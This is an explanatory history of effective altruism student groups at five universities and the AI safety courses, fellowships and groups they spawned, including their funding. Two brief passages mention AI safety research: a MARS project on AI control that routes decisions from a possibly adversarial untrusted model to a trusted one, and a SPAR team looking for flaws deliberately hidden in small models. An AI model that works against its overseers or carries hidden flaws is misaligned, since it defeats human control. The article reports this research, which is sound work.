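# Organizers of leading effective altruism student groups and the AI safety groups they started

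## The five student groups and the people who built them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good, then act on what they find. It took shape among philosophers at Oxford around 2009, and students spread it to other universities within a few years. At first, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley mostly asked students to give money to unusually effective charities. Over the following decade, several of them began to spend much of their effort steering students toward work on the risks of advanced AI.

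Two more ideas, longtermism and AI safety, explain that change. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Its supporters usually argue that if humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than live now, so preventing extinction matters enormously. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research on getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment) and policy work (AI governance). A student who accepts longtermism and thinks AI might cause extinction has a strong reason to build a career in AI safety.

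### What an organizer does in a year

An organizer is a student or recent graduate who runs a university group, paid or unpaid. The work starts before term. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who took over Stanford's group in 2019, told the career advice charity 80,000 Hours that he spent the summer reading and questioning earlier organizers at Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. The organizers then sent individual messages and emails and posted on Facebook. A talk by the philosopher William MacAskill fell on the same day as a fair for student societies, so they came with flyers and cardboard signs.

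Some recruiting efforts yield little. Richard (2015), in *Stanford EA History and Lessons Learned*, counted one recruit from blind emails, while notices on two online forums brought in perhaps a quarter of the regulars.

Newcomers usually join an introductory fellowship next, a course of weekly small-group discussions of set readings. Despite the name, participants are usually not paid. Scott and Wall-Feng sat in on the second week of Harvard's seven-week version, the Arete Fellowship, for *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a 2023 article in *The Harvard Crimson*. Two student leaders took four fellows through terms such as "counterfactual impact", the difference between what happens if you act and what happens if you don't. Then they asked each fellow which of four charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell they would fund, and why. The reporters thought it felt like a class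 section.

Discussion group size seems to matter a good deal. According to Jeyapragasan's *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), the first Stanford fellowship put 15 to 20 people in one weekly discussion with catered food. One of them stayed involved, largely because of a friendship with an organizer. After Jeyapragasan assigned each organizer two to five fellows instead, attendance and reading improved, and one to three people a quarter became highly engaged organizers. The difference is large, although there was no control group and other things at Stanford were changing at the same time.

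Alongside the course, the groups hold one-to-one meetings about students' plans, host outside speakers, and organize shared meals and retreats. Trevor Levin, a co-president of Harvard's university-wide group, advised holding retreats early in the semester, when people are less busy, and leaving plenty of time for private conversation. Berkeley's organizers tried to arrange a retreat in spring 2016, but it fell through.

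Finding a successor is the last job of the year, and it is easy to neglect. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Jeyapragasan for 80,000 Hours, estimated that a quarter or a third of a student group's undergraduates leave every year. Jeyapragasan advised finding one or two people who could keep the group going for at least three more years. He also passed on a rule from Yale's organizers to avoid having a sole president who leaves the following year, because a president who stays on can advise the next one.

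### Oxford

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and its early recommendations, such as malaria nets and deworming, addressed global poverty. 80,000 Hours followed in October 2011. According to Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism*, the leaders of the two projects had decided that August to put both under one charity, and on December 5 they voted to name it the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nobody planned for "effective altruism" to become the name of a movement. Ord and MacAskill founded the Centre (CEA) in 2012, and it now supports EA groups worldwide.

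Oxford's students have had the movement's headquarters in their own city, yet the public record of their group's leaders is surprisingly thin. An undated listing for Oxford University Effective Altruism names James Aung as organizer and high-impact careers as a main goal. EA Oxford later advertised for one or two more organizers to help with a reapplication for the coming academic year, and offered £250 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. The advertisement weakly suggests that even Oxford's group had to work to find new organizers, but these notices are not enough to compile a list of its presidents.

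### Cambridge

Cambridge at first had several groups rather than one. Nick Robinson, a student, led a chapter of Giving What We Can, which *Making Cam-paign-bridge*, in the student newspaper Varsity, described as a way to find the charities that do most against global poverty. St John's Effective Altruists, a college branch, dates from 2012. Jamie Bernardi was its president in 2016–17, and Annanay Kapila was vice-president.

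Three societies, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and Future of Sentience Cambridge, merged to form EA Cambridge on Friday, April 28. The invitation gives no year, but the weekday fits 2017. The launch party was at Downing College, and Kapila was the contact for questions. EA Cambridge's *Our Committee*, a later, undated page, lists James Lester, a third-year economics student, as president and Jim Buhler as community manager. Lester had joined through the introductory fellowship in his first year. Robert Harling, an earlier community manager, was by then directing the Meridian Office, where the group met and worked.

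### Harvard

Harvard's undergraduate group started around 2013. Ben Kuhn, its co-president, wrote in 2014 about how hard it was to get anyone to join. He was inviting people to work out how to do the most good in the world, and he realized this sounded crazy. But he came to think his real mistake was letting people see that he knew it, because they lost interest once they sensed he felt "goofy" about the pitch. Clever advertising and famous speakers, including the philosopher Peter Singer, did attract people.

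Marka Ellertson was president by September 2022, and by spring 2023 the president was Nikola Jurkovic, who had discovered EA in the comments under a YouTube video about veganism. Jurkovic guessed that 20 to 50 students took part in regular activities, with dozens more in the introductory fellowships and hundreds on the mailing lists. Daniela Shuman and Will Nickols ran the Arete Fellowship, which had enrolled about 40 people the previous fall. The group held no central meetings, so students who finished the fellowship joined whichever side group suited them.

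### Berkeley

Ajeya Cotra founded the Effective Altruists of Berkeley, according to her biography at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In spring 2015 she and Oliver Habryka taught a student-led course on EA, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Effective Altruists of Berkeley* (2015) describes. Eighteen students enrolled, and 12 to 15 usually came. A $10,000 grant paid for "giving games", in which each student got $20 a week to give to one of two charities. Once, the whole class had to agree on a single recipient, and they argued for over an hour about whether to choose a foundation for research on aging or one that fights iodine deficiency. The club had four members and held no events of its own that year. Cotra, Habryka, Rohin Shah and Davis Foote were among those present at the interview.

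A year later, EA Berkeley was a proper organization. *EA Berkeley Spring 2016 Retrospective*, by Shah, Cotra and colleagues, describes a conference with 70 to 80 attendees, a second run of the course and social events every two weeks. The group also ran over 1,100 quick giving games, which brought in about 300 mailing-list sign-ups, but Shah, Cotra and colleagues judged that these were not worthwhile.

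### Stanford: a group that depended on one or two people

Stanford shows best how fragile these groups are, because it nearly lost a successful one.

University approval took more than two years. Richard suspected that members had put staff off at their first meeting by hinting that other student groups were less effective than they could be. Their tie to an outside network, THINK, also counted against them. Kelsey Piper, the student group's founder, thought officials feared that outsiders would use Stanford's name for publicity or fundraising. No meeting in the first year drew more than four people, but by July 2015, 20 to 25 came regularly, twice a week. Richard warned that the next trouble would probably come when the original members graduated.

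It came within a year. Piper herself graduated in 2016, and that year, in CEA's words, the group "went dark". People moved away, one active member remained for a few years, and nobody new became deeply engaged. CEA wrote this in a December 2021 post recruiting full-time organizers, so it had a reason to emphasize the loss. "Dark" is a little strong, since Jake McKinnon, the one real organizer, kept up poorly attended weekly discussions and the occasional talk. Still, Jeyapragasan's experience fits CEA's account. He found 80,000 Hours through a web search after his first year, went to a few Stanford meetings, and drifted away for about three years. The discussions were clever and fast, but he felt out of his depth and they weren't helping him decide what to do.

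The revival depended on luck. Jeyapragasan got a place at CEA's 2019 retreat for North American organizers only because another Stanford member couldn't go. There he learned of a CEA grant that would pay for 20 hours of organizing a week. Meanwhile, McKinnon had begun spending significant time looking for a successor. Jeyapragasan started in September 2019 and worked about 40 hours a week alongside a master's degree, though he thought 10 to 20 would have covered the most useful parts. He borrowed the fellowship syllabus from Harvard, a careers worksheet from London, and retreat plans from Yale.

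The first year produced five to ten committed organizers, and most of the visible growth came in the second. By August 2021, members had helped start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, whose conference drew over 1,000 people. Jeyapragasan described the group at that time as one of the largest in EA. He acknowledged that he had advantages, including pay, the Bay Area's community and some very able colleagues.

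I don't think this proves that one energetic person is enough. Having twenty-five regulars did not save the group in 2016, because too many of the people who kept it running left at about the same time and no one had the job of replacing them. In 2019 an outgoing organizer looked for a successor, and a funder paid for the successor's time.

### From giving to AI

The early programs focused on charitable giving. In 2016, Berkeley's organizers counted at least nine students who had pledged a tenth of their income, which Giving What We Can valued at $540,000. But one team in the 2015 Berkeley course had already wanted to spend its project money on joint research between the university's computer scientists and mathematicians and institutes such as MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its idea lost to a pledge drive.

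By 2021 Stanford's organizers had switched from promoting donations to promoting careers. Jeyapragasan had found students much more receptive to talk of careers, since many had little money, some distrusted philanthropy, and nearly all were wondering what to do with their lives. A group that asks for careers rather than money will tend to favor problems that lack people more than funds over cheap, proven health programs, and Jeyapragasan thought longtermist causes were such problems. He believed that all of the group's core members were choosing careers mainly by what would most improve the long-term future.

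Harvard's group had gone at least as far. Zazie Huml, who joined in about 2022 and later led its global health work, recalled of that time, "It was only focused on longtermism and AI." Jurkovic answered that the group tried not to present unfairly biased views of any problem, but he guessed that more members worked on AI than on anything else. Both accounts can be true. The Arete Fellowship still gave weeks to global health and animal welfare and introduced longtermism in week five, but the students who stayed on afterward mostly worked on topics from the last part of the syllabus. A separate organization with many of the same members ran Harvard's AI safety program.

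The shift toward AI was never complete, and it may have eased as AI safety groups took over that work. *Effective Altruism Cambridge* lists five themed weeks for the group's main introductory course in autumn 2025, one of which, "Smarter than Us", was about AI. The latest events on the *Effective Altruism Oxford* page included talks on charitable giving and on the evolution of sentience. Stanford's students lean more toward AI, and the manifesto on Stanford EA's 2026 website lists it first among world-changing technologies.

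### The groups in 2026

Cambridge's leadership is the most clearly documented in public. EA Cambridge's *What We Do* names Mike Wilson, a philosophy student, as president and Jian Xin as director and full-time organizer. The page is undated, but it also lists a lead for the Project-Based Fellowship, the course the group was running in autumn 2025.

Stanford's group is active but again short of leaders. It runs a seven-week reading group named Arete, like Harvard's. The organizers ask for new board members on Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* page because earlier leaders are taking leave "for career opportunities". The page lists no current president, and several alumni entries still have the placeholder "Alumni Name".

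Neither the Oxford group's page on the student union's website nor its Forum listing names an organizer. The newest events on the listing are dated February 27 and March 4 with no year, so they don't show whether the group is active in 2026. The Harvard and Berkeley leaders named here held their posts in 2023 and 2016, respectively, too long ago to show who runs either group now.

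## How AI safety groups and courses grew out of them

Most of the AI safety work at these universities began with a few people, usually from the EA group, meeting to discuss papers. Newcomers couldn't follow the papers, so somebody wrote a syllabus, and the meetings became a course that other people could teach. When the course drew students who had no interest in EA, the organizers set up a separate group for them. Several of these groups later became organizations with paid staff. Organizers at Cambridge went through these steps in order, and organizers elsewhere could use the Cambridge course and skip the early ones.

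### Why the organizers wanted separate groups

Organizers started AI safety groups and courses mainly to recruit computer scientists. AI safety needed them, and the name "effective altruism" doesn't suggest anything about computers. In spring 2022, Georgia Tech's EA group ran an AI safety course for 33 people, about 30 of whom had no previous contact with the group. The group was only about six months old, which makes that number less surprising.

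Oxford's organizers saw much the same thing after launching that January as part of an AI group. Advertising to people interested in AI reached far more technical students than past advertising about EA or longtermism, and the organizers found it surprisingly easy to interest them in AI safety without mentioning either. One drawback they noticed was that recruiting people already keen on AI narrowed the range of opinion in the group. They have since said that they no longer endorse everything in their account.

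Xander Davies, who started Harvard's AI safety group, wanted to make room for students with other motives, including curiosity about a hard technical problem. But he acknowledged that his group followed a full semester of outreach about existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Organizers had given away copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the subject, and held reading groups and weekly dinners. Davies thought this outreach explained a large part of his group's success, so that success is weak evidence that an AI safety group can succeed without an EA group's recruiting.

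The model spread fast. In one semester of 2022, nine universities ran the Cambridge curriculum: Cambridge itself, Oxford, Harvard, Stanford, MIT, Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Around 16 student groups were then doing significant AI safety work, and by November there were about 30. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide based on the opinions of organizers from 13 groups, later put the worldwide total at about 70, many of them spun out of EA groups. In 2026, organizers trying to start new groups found existing ones at only 37 of the top 100 American universities.

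### Cambridge: a course becomes BlueDot Impact

In 2020 the only regular AI safety event in Cambridge was a discussion group that suited almost no one. Beginners came once and didn't return, while experienced members kept explaining the same ideas. In November, Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge discussed this with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the University of Cambridge, who offered to write a curriculum. This led to AGI Safety Fundamentals, a program on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can). Ngo designed the curriculum and Erwan ran the program, according to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*.

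They first tried it with ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world, who could then teach later rounds. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, each led seven weeks of discussion with five of them between January and March 2021. For the summer round, Erwan expected about 50 applications and got more than 250, perhaps partly because so many people were in lockdown. EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators.

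The format came from EA's introductory fellowship. After an introduction to machine learning, groups of about five met online for 90 minutes a week for seven weeks, with roughly two hours of reading before each meeting. The organizers matched people by technical expertise, knowledge of AI safety and career stage. The readings covered why advanced AI might be dangerous and some proposed remedies, such as reward modeling, which trains a system on people's judgments of its behavior. Participants could then spend four weeks on a project.

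About 71% of participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions. The later courses had an average completion rate of about 75%, while the rate for large open online courses is often around 20%. This comparison makes the Cambridge courses look slightly better than they should, because their participants had to apply and someone noticed if they were absent.

Some researchers saw no need for the course, because they had taught themselves from papers and blog posts and thought any serious newcomer could do the same. The organizers replied that self-study wasted months and put off people too shy to approach researchers. A more worrying objection was that the course would advertise AGI and inspire some students to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organizers pointed out that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT, a course could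 hardly add much to the attention AGI was getting. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nearly two years after the first round, so the argument about attention can't have justified the decision to start.

Jamie Bernardi, the former president of St John's Effective Altruists, had worked as a machine learning engineer and was doing independent safety research when he began running the AI safety course in 2021. He planned to continue his research, but demand for the course soon took over his time. Bernardi (2023) writes in *Jamie Bernardi* that this demand led him, Will Saunter (also from St John's) and a third co-founder, Erwan, to start BlueDot Impact in August 2022. They wanted an organization that only ran courses.

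BlueDot grew quickly. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in the 2022 AI safety course, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By 2026 the total was over 10,000, including people who took courses on AI governance and biosecurity. BlueDot now also runs in-person programs and awards grants. It moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and has a staff of 20, with Erwan as chief executive. BlueDot's short history of itself no longer mentions EA and begins with "reading groups at the University of Cambridge", without naming EA Cambridge.

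### Two more Cambridge offshoots

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) started in April 2021 and covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. Its main activity was a summer research fellowship founded by Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College. For 2023 the fellowship moved to a new nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), and CERI went back to being a student group. The organizers had grown tired of having to distinguish CERI from SERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI.

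That summer, 31 fellows came to Cambridge for two months, chosen from more than 600 applicants. *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (Trinity College, Cambridge, 2023) describes projects on climate tipping points, new AI designs and catastrophic biological risks. Each fellow had a mentor, usually a more senior researcher, and a research manager who helped refine the project before it began. Shiralkar cared more about making the fellows better researchers than about publications.

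ERA has since moved toward AI. By 2024 its fellows were calling the program ERA:AI, and as of 2026 its staff includes specialists in AI governance and technical research.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a more local operation, says in its mission statement that it focuses on doing technical research and getting more people to do it. Its listing at Cambridge SU, the students' union, also includes policy work, a six-week "Fast-Track" course, paper discussions with visiting researchers, and MARS, which pairs students with experienced researchers.

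MARS recruits well beyond Cambridge. *Summer research fellowship for computer science students* (Dollman, 2026) advertised it to students in Florida. One project it described was about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against you. Students would build and test a system that hands decisions from an untrusted model to a trusted one.

Justin Dollman was the Hub's co-director in April 2026. Harrison held the same title a year earlier, when he advertised for another full-time leader in *What I Love About AI Safety Fieldbuilding at Cambridge*. His post shows that the Hub was still close to EA. He asked readers to share the advertisement with their local EA or AI safety group, and he listed thinking about the strategy of "the EA/AI safety community" among the job's attractions. The Hub's staff worked in the Meridian Office, where EA Cambridge also met.

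### Stanford: a faculty initiative and a research program

Professors had much more say in Stanford's first offshoot. In 2018 Stephen Luby, who studies infectious disease, and Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, began developing a class for first-year students on preventing human extinction. The class led to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which launched on May 15, 2020, inside the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Luby and Edwards directed it, and Jeyapragasan was their student collaborator.

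SERI gave students something to do after a reading group. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* describes a ten-week summer program with researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which students studied subjects such as the nuclear hotline and how suddenly AI might become powerful. One reading group covered *The Precipice*, and another, run jointly with Cambridge, covered biosecurity. Speakers at the April 2021 conference included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty.

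The two directors disagreed about AI. Edwards had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some cared more about AI destroying humanity. In a 2023 Washington Post feature, republished by the Anchorage Daily News, he dismissed the idea that AI could take over enough computers to destroy humanity as "not happening." He thought there would be too many humans in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. Luby seemed to find the arguments more persuasive, and rearranged his lessons to emphasize near-term risks. SERI is still active, and its *Stanford Cascading Risk Study* page links to a 2026 symposium on emerging technologies and existential risk.

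SERI's most successful program, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (SERI MATS), dealt only with AI and began with a trial in late 2021. Its organizers asked the facilitators of the Cambridge course to name promising participants, interviewed them, and paid those they chose to work ten hours a week for six weeks. Hubinger was the only mentor. Each scholar read through his list, chose an existing piece of alignment research, and rewrote it more clearly and at greater length. Hubinger then used the results to decide who would go on to two months of original research. The first year of SERI MATS depended directly on the first year of AGI Safety Fundamentals, whose participants included people who wanted to work on alignment but had few places to go next.

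Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, who had worked on SERI's hackathons and summer programs, ran the first round of SERI MATS, according to the grant description *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang*. For the second round, SERI worked with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that also handled Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* grants. By October 2022, when *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) announced the winter round, Hubinger was one of 17 mentors.

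The program later left Stanford and became an independent organization called MATS. Ryan Kidd, one of the three who announced that winter round, is now its co-executive director. He had discovered EA during his doctorate in quantum physics. In an interview with Erwan for BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, he said MATS had grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows and that he hoped to expand it tenfold again.

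The student group Stanford AI Alignment came afterward, and its founder, Gabriel Mukobi, took the familiar route through EA. He was mainly concerned about animal welfare when he joined Stanford EA, and at first he found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He announced the new group in summer 2022 with a drawing of a tree. The soil represented a broad mass of students, the roots represented the most promising of them, and the trunk represented the pipeline that would carry them into the field. He planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because he worried about the group's reputation.

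That September, Mukobi emailed students about a for-credit seminar on AI safety, offering free boba tea but not mentioning EA or longtermism. By July 2023, 100 students had completed the group's introductory and intermediate discussions. Mukobi had graduated that June and was starting a master's degree. The group helped run a research program with Berkeley and Georgia Tech that fall. The sources name no leader after him.

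### Harvard: a small group that reads together

Davies made the Harvard AI Safety Team selective from the start. In spring 2022 he wrote individually to people he knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. Members had to be considering a career in alignment and take the subject seriously, but their knowledge of it could vary widely. After three months the team had more than 15 active members.

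They met on Mondays for two hours, with dinner. Nobody had to prepare, because members spent about half of each meeting silently reading the same printed paper and then discussed it. Davies found that this made meetings easy to plan and that "everyone has always done the reading." He chose mostly technical papers and kept general talk about existential risk to a minimum. He worried that some students might go on to build dangerous systems, the same objection the Cambridge organizers had faced.

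EA organizers had helped Davies, who wrote that the group would not have happened without three people, including Trevor Levin. The team had 35 members from Harvard and MIT when The Harvard Crimson reported on it in March 2023, and about 50 more students were in its fellowship. Davies was director and Max Nadeau was his deputy. Members were working on ways to detect unusual behavior in AI systems and to find the parts of a system responsible for a given behavior.

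AI safety groups kept the practice of reading during meetings. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes how Harvard's group and its MIT counterpart reworked Ngo's curriculum into eight two-hour meetings with all the reading done in the room. The syllabus in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) still runs for eight weeks with no work outside the meetings. In a poll of organizers at a workshop for AI safety groups, nine wanted readings done in session and two didn't.

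Harvard's group is now called the AI Safety Student Team and includes both policy and technical researchers. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a separate organization, supports the Harvard and MIT groups.

### Berkeley and the origin of SPAR

Berkeley's AI safety group is the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS). EA Berkeley ran its own AI safety activities in 2022. BASIS is best known for the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), in which researchers lead small teams of students on semester-long projects.

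Today's SPAR began at Berkeley in spring 2023, with 12 researchers and 38 participants, according to *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023). Stanford AI Alignment had already run a "Supervised Program in Alignment Research", and Mukobi and Aaron Scher gave the Berkeley organizers its materials. BASIS also took the program's name and borrowed ideas from research projects at Oxford.

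Every campus could offer an introductory course, but good students who finished it had no obvious next step. The organizers wanted to provide one. MATS mentors were usually well-established researchers, but BASIS thought graduate students and recent MATS scholars could supervise undergraduates if they had a good project in mind. Marius Hobbhahn, then a MATS scholar, led a team looking for flaws that someone had deliberately hidden in small models.

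The organizers saved a great deal of time during the semester by leaving supervision to mentors. This also made them slow to notice when a project was going wrong, as they acknowledged in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley*.

Groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford ran the next round together and opened it to students around the world (*SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*). By its fifth round SPAR had outgrown the student groups, and it moved to Kairos, a new organization for field-building (bringing people into a field and training them). Kairos also took on a mentorship program for organizers that CEA's groups team had recently spun off, according to *Introducing Kairos*. *SPAR Spring 2026* advertised more than 130 projects, over ten times as many as in the first round. The organizers who were seeding new groups in 2026 named BASIS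 among the best sources of new people for the field.

### Oxford: an AI society instead of an EA group

Oxford's AI safety group had the loosest connection to an EA group. The OxAI Safety Hub started in January 2022, and Catherine Brewer, an early organizer, received a small Open Philanthropy grant to support it. Its first speaker event drew about 70 people, and 65 signed up for AGI Safety Fundamentals. Its research projects, which Berkeley later learned from, needed only about an hour a week from an expert, which mattered because experts were scarce.

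In summer 2024, OxAI's safety and governance team left to form an independent organization, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). OAISI's *Current members* lists Nick Marsh and Gracie Green as co-founders and Rohan Selva-Radov as president at the time. The group has held a two-week machine learning bootcamp called ARBOx and weekly dinners where researchers discuss new technical work.

The Oxford group, OAISI, began outside EA, but its newer committee list, which appears to be for the 2025–26 academic year, names James Lester, a former EA Cambridge president, as president and Juliana Eberschlag as programme manager. Lester became concerned about extreme risks from AI through EA in 2022, was an ERA fellow in 2024, and then moved to Oxford for a master's degree. On the OAISI page, he particularly invites people from EA to get in touch.

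### How much distance to keep

Organizers still disagree about how separate EA and AI safety groups should be. Some contributors to *AI Safety University Organizing* worried that EA would put off students curious about AI, that AI would put off students curious about EA, and that EA's reputation would damage that of the AI safety groups. Others thought the two groups motivated each other's members, especially where the same people ran both. One compromise was to hold an occasional joint event and otherwise let the communities develop separately.

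About 15 organizers polled at the workshop were less enthusiastic than that compromise suggests. Nine disagreed that it was fine to share socials or coworking sessions with the campus EA club, while three and a half agreed (the half vote presumably came from someone undecided). Eight agreed that they should try to work with an AI ethics club if their campus had one, and only half a vote went against.

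## Who paid the organizers, and the dispute over pay and recruitment

EA groups and AI safety groups overlap less in their funders than in their organizers. EA groups now apply to CEA, which pays for books and snacks but not for anyone's time, while AI safety groups apply to Kairos, which raised $50 million in 2026. For a few years before that, both kinds of group could pay their student leaders, sometimes generously. Critics objected to the pay and to the recruiting it supported.

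### CEA's campus jobs

CEA first paid organizers through Community Building Grants, which funded them for a year at a time. By December 2021 CEA had identified many problems with the grants. It had never decided what university groups were meant to achieve, grantees couldn't plan ahead, and some had to hold other jobs. Some grantees also feared losing both their income and a meaningful career if they failed to meet "certain opaque standards." CEA apologized for these problems.

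Its replacement, the Campus Specialist program, offered jobs at CEA. A specialist would work for at least two years building up the group at a chosen university, and could spend 30% of the time on other projects. Starting pay for someone with no work experience was $66,900 to $80,000 in the US and £42,200 to £46,300 in the UK. CEA wanted at least a dozen top universities to have a "Campus Centre" by 2024, each with an office, full-time staff and dozens of engaged students.

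CEA estimated that a specialist's work could be worth far more than these salaries. It supposed that a very good specialist would help ten people a year into high-impact careers, and that each would create an extra $2 million of value annually for 40 years. Discounted at 20% a year, that came to about $80 million. CEA acknowledged that the true figure was lower, since some of the ten would have found such careers anyway. But even a tenth of it would justify almost any salary, so the estimate was little help in deciding what to pay.

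The program closed in 2022. The head of the groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) explained in *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming* that CEA had tried to serve too many kinds of group at once. Organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's support 4.2 out of 7 on average and help from others 5.1. CEA had heard that organizers wanted more management, but weekly remote calls with a manager were less useful than it had hoped. It also worried that it had discouraged others from experimenting by seeming to own the field. The EA Infrastructure Fund, another source of grants, also stopped funding most university groups, and *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* directed them to Open Philanthropy and CEA.

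CEA continued to help new organizers through its University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP), which gave them a plan for their first semester, training, regular calls with an experienced organizer, money for expenses and a stipend. In late 2023 CEA merged UGAP into its Organizer Support Program, which also accepted established groups. The CEA Groups Team (2024) wrote in *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* that it suspended the guaranteed stipends at the same time because it believed the money could do more elsewhere. The merged program still runs and offers at least three meetings with a mentor but no stipend, though CEA asks people to get in touch if the lack of a stipend affects whether they can apply (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*).

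### Open Philanthropy takes over

Open Philanthropy launched its University Organizer Fellowship in 2022. Organizers at any university in the world could apply, and their groups could focus on EA, longtermism, AI safety, forecasting or related subjects. Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who worked on the program, explained it in a post.

Bergal looked for organizers who were truth-seeking, understood their subject or knew the limits of their understanding, cared about the group, and wouldn't put people off. She ranked ambition lower. She thought ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the ideas might be riskier than unambitious ones, because they could misrepresent the ideas to more people. She relaxed the standard in places far from any EA community, where a better candidate was unlikely to appear soon. According to Bergal and Zabel, Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the first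 78 organizers it evaluated directly.

By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.9 million for organizers in more than 100 places, including all five universities. That is roughly $50,000 per place in less than two years. A smaller program, the Century Fellowship, offered over $100,000 a year for two years to people it considered especially promising, some of them full-time organizers.

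Zabel wanted to fund AI safety groups as well as EA groups because she doubted that EA was the best way to recruit people. Most people working on longtermist projects had arrived through EA's philosophical arguments and recruited others the same way. But she thought this approach would seem oddly narrow to people who first encountered the evidence about AI on its own, because it asks students to accept a series of ideas before they get to AI. Many people already think human extinction would be terrible, "no fancy philosophy needed." She also thought groups were strongest when their organizers knew and loved the subject. Paying organizers would look less strange in an AI safety group than in an EA group, because technology jobs pay well and an AI safety group doesn't imply that its spending is the best possible use of money.

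Zabel's argument for higher pay began with how much groups differed, even at top universities. A median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. She was confident that, barring other harms, raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if it made a very strong group five percentage points more likely.

Suppose an organizer works ten hours a week for 30 weeks, so the raise costs $4,500 a year. If it produces a very strong group one time in twenty, each additional such group costs $90,000. If a very strong group has eight strong members and a median group has four, each extra strong member costs $22,500. A funder that values a good career change at millions of dollars should readily pay that.

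The five-percentage-point figure is the weak point of the argument, because large differences between groups suggest that organizers matter but don't show that better pay produces better organizers. One of Zabel's own worries was that higher pay could attract people who care mainly about the money, since group organizing is hard to measure and her team had little time to vet applicants. She called the raise an experiment worth trying for a few years.

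The offshoots received much larger sums than individual organizers did. Two of the amounts below come from Longterm Wiki's copies of the funder's records, *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office* and *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support*.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | $1,500,000 over two years | Student fellowships, research, speakers, faculty support | Open Philanthropy |
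| SERI MATS, second cohort | $1,008,127 in three grants | Talks, workshops and research mentorship | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $2,185,741 in four grants | Mostly the Harvard and MIT student groups | Open Philanthropy |
| Harvard AI Safety Team, through CEA | $250,000 (2022) | A temporary office for one year | Longterm Wiki |
| Kairos | $886,285 (2024) | Advising, workshops and mentorship for AI safety groups | Longterm Wiki |

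One year of office space at Harvard cost about $7,000 per member, even counting the 35 members the team had by the following March.

### From paid organizers to paid expenses

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors. The clearest figures for the effect on student groups come from the Netherlands, where 291 people completed an introductory fellowship in 2022 and 212 did in 2023 (Leong, 2024). This 27% fall is from only one country, and ChatGPT, also released in November 2022, may have drawn some students straight to AI safety instead.

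Open Philanthropy kept paying organizers for two more years. In December 2024, Eli Rose announced that it would stop taking applications from EA groups at the end of the month and leave those groups to CEA. It would also stop offering new stipends to undergraduates, whatever their group's subject. Undergraduates in the US had typically been paid about $21 to $27 an hour. Graduate students in AI safety groups could still apply for pay. Rose overlooked this at first and added it a month later to *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024).

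Grants from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) are modest. Between August 2023 and June 2024, the CEA Groups Team gave $122,077 to 52 groups, or about $2,350 each. CEA's *Group Support Grants* now sets a default of $4,500 to $9,000 a year for larger groups, with up to $6 per person for snacks at an event and $150 per person for a two-night retreat. An organizer must first pass an interview about EA and how to run a group. About three quarters of active lead organizers pass.

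On July 22, 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its university program and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, saying that organizers benefited from more active support than it had given them. Kairos created the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives organizers a mentor, $500 to start a group, and more money once they have drafted a budget. Many organizers now spend through a capped payment card, whereas Open Philanthropy sent money to their bank accounts. Kairos said total funding for groups would stay about the same.

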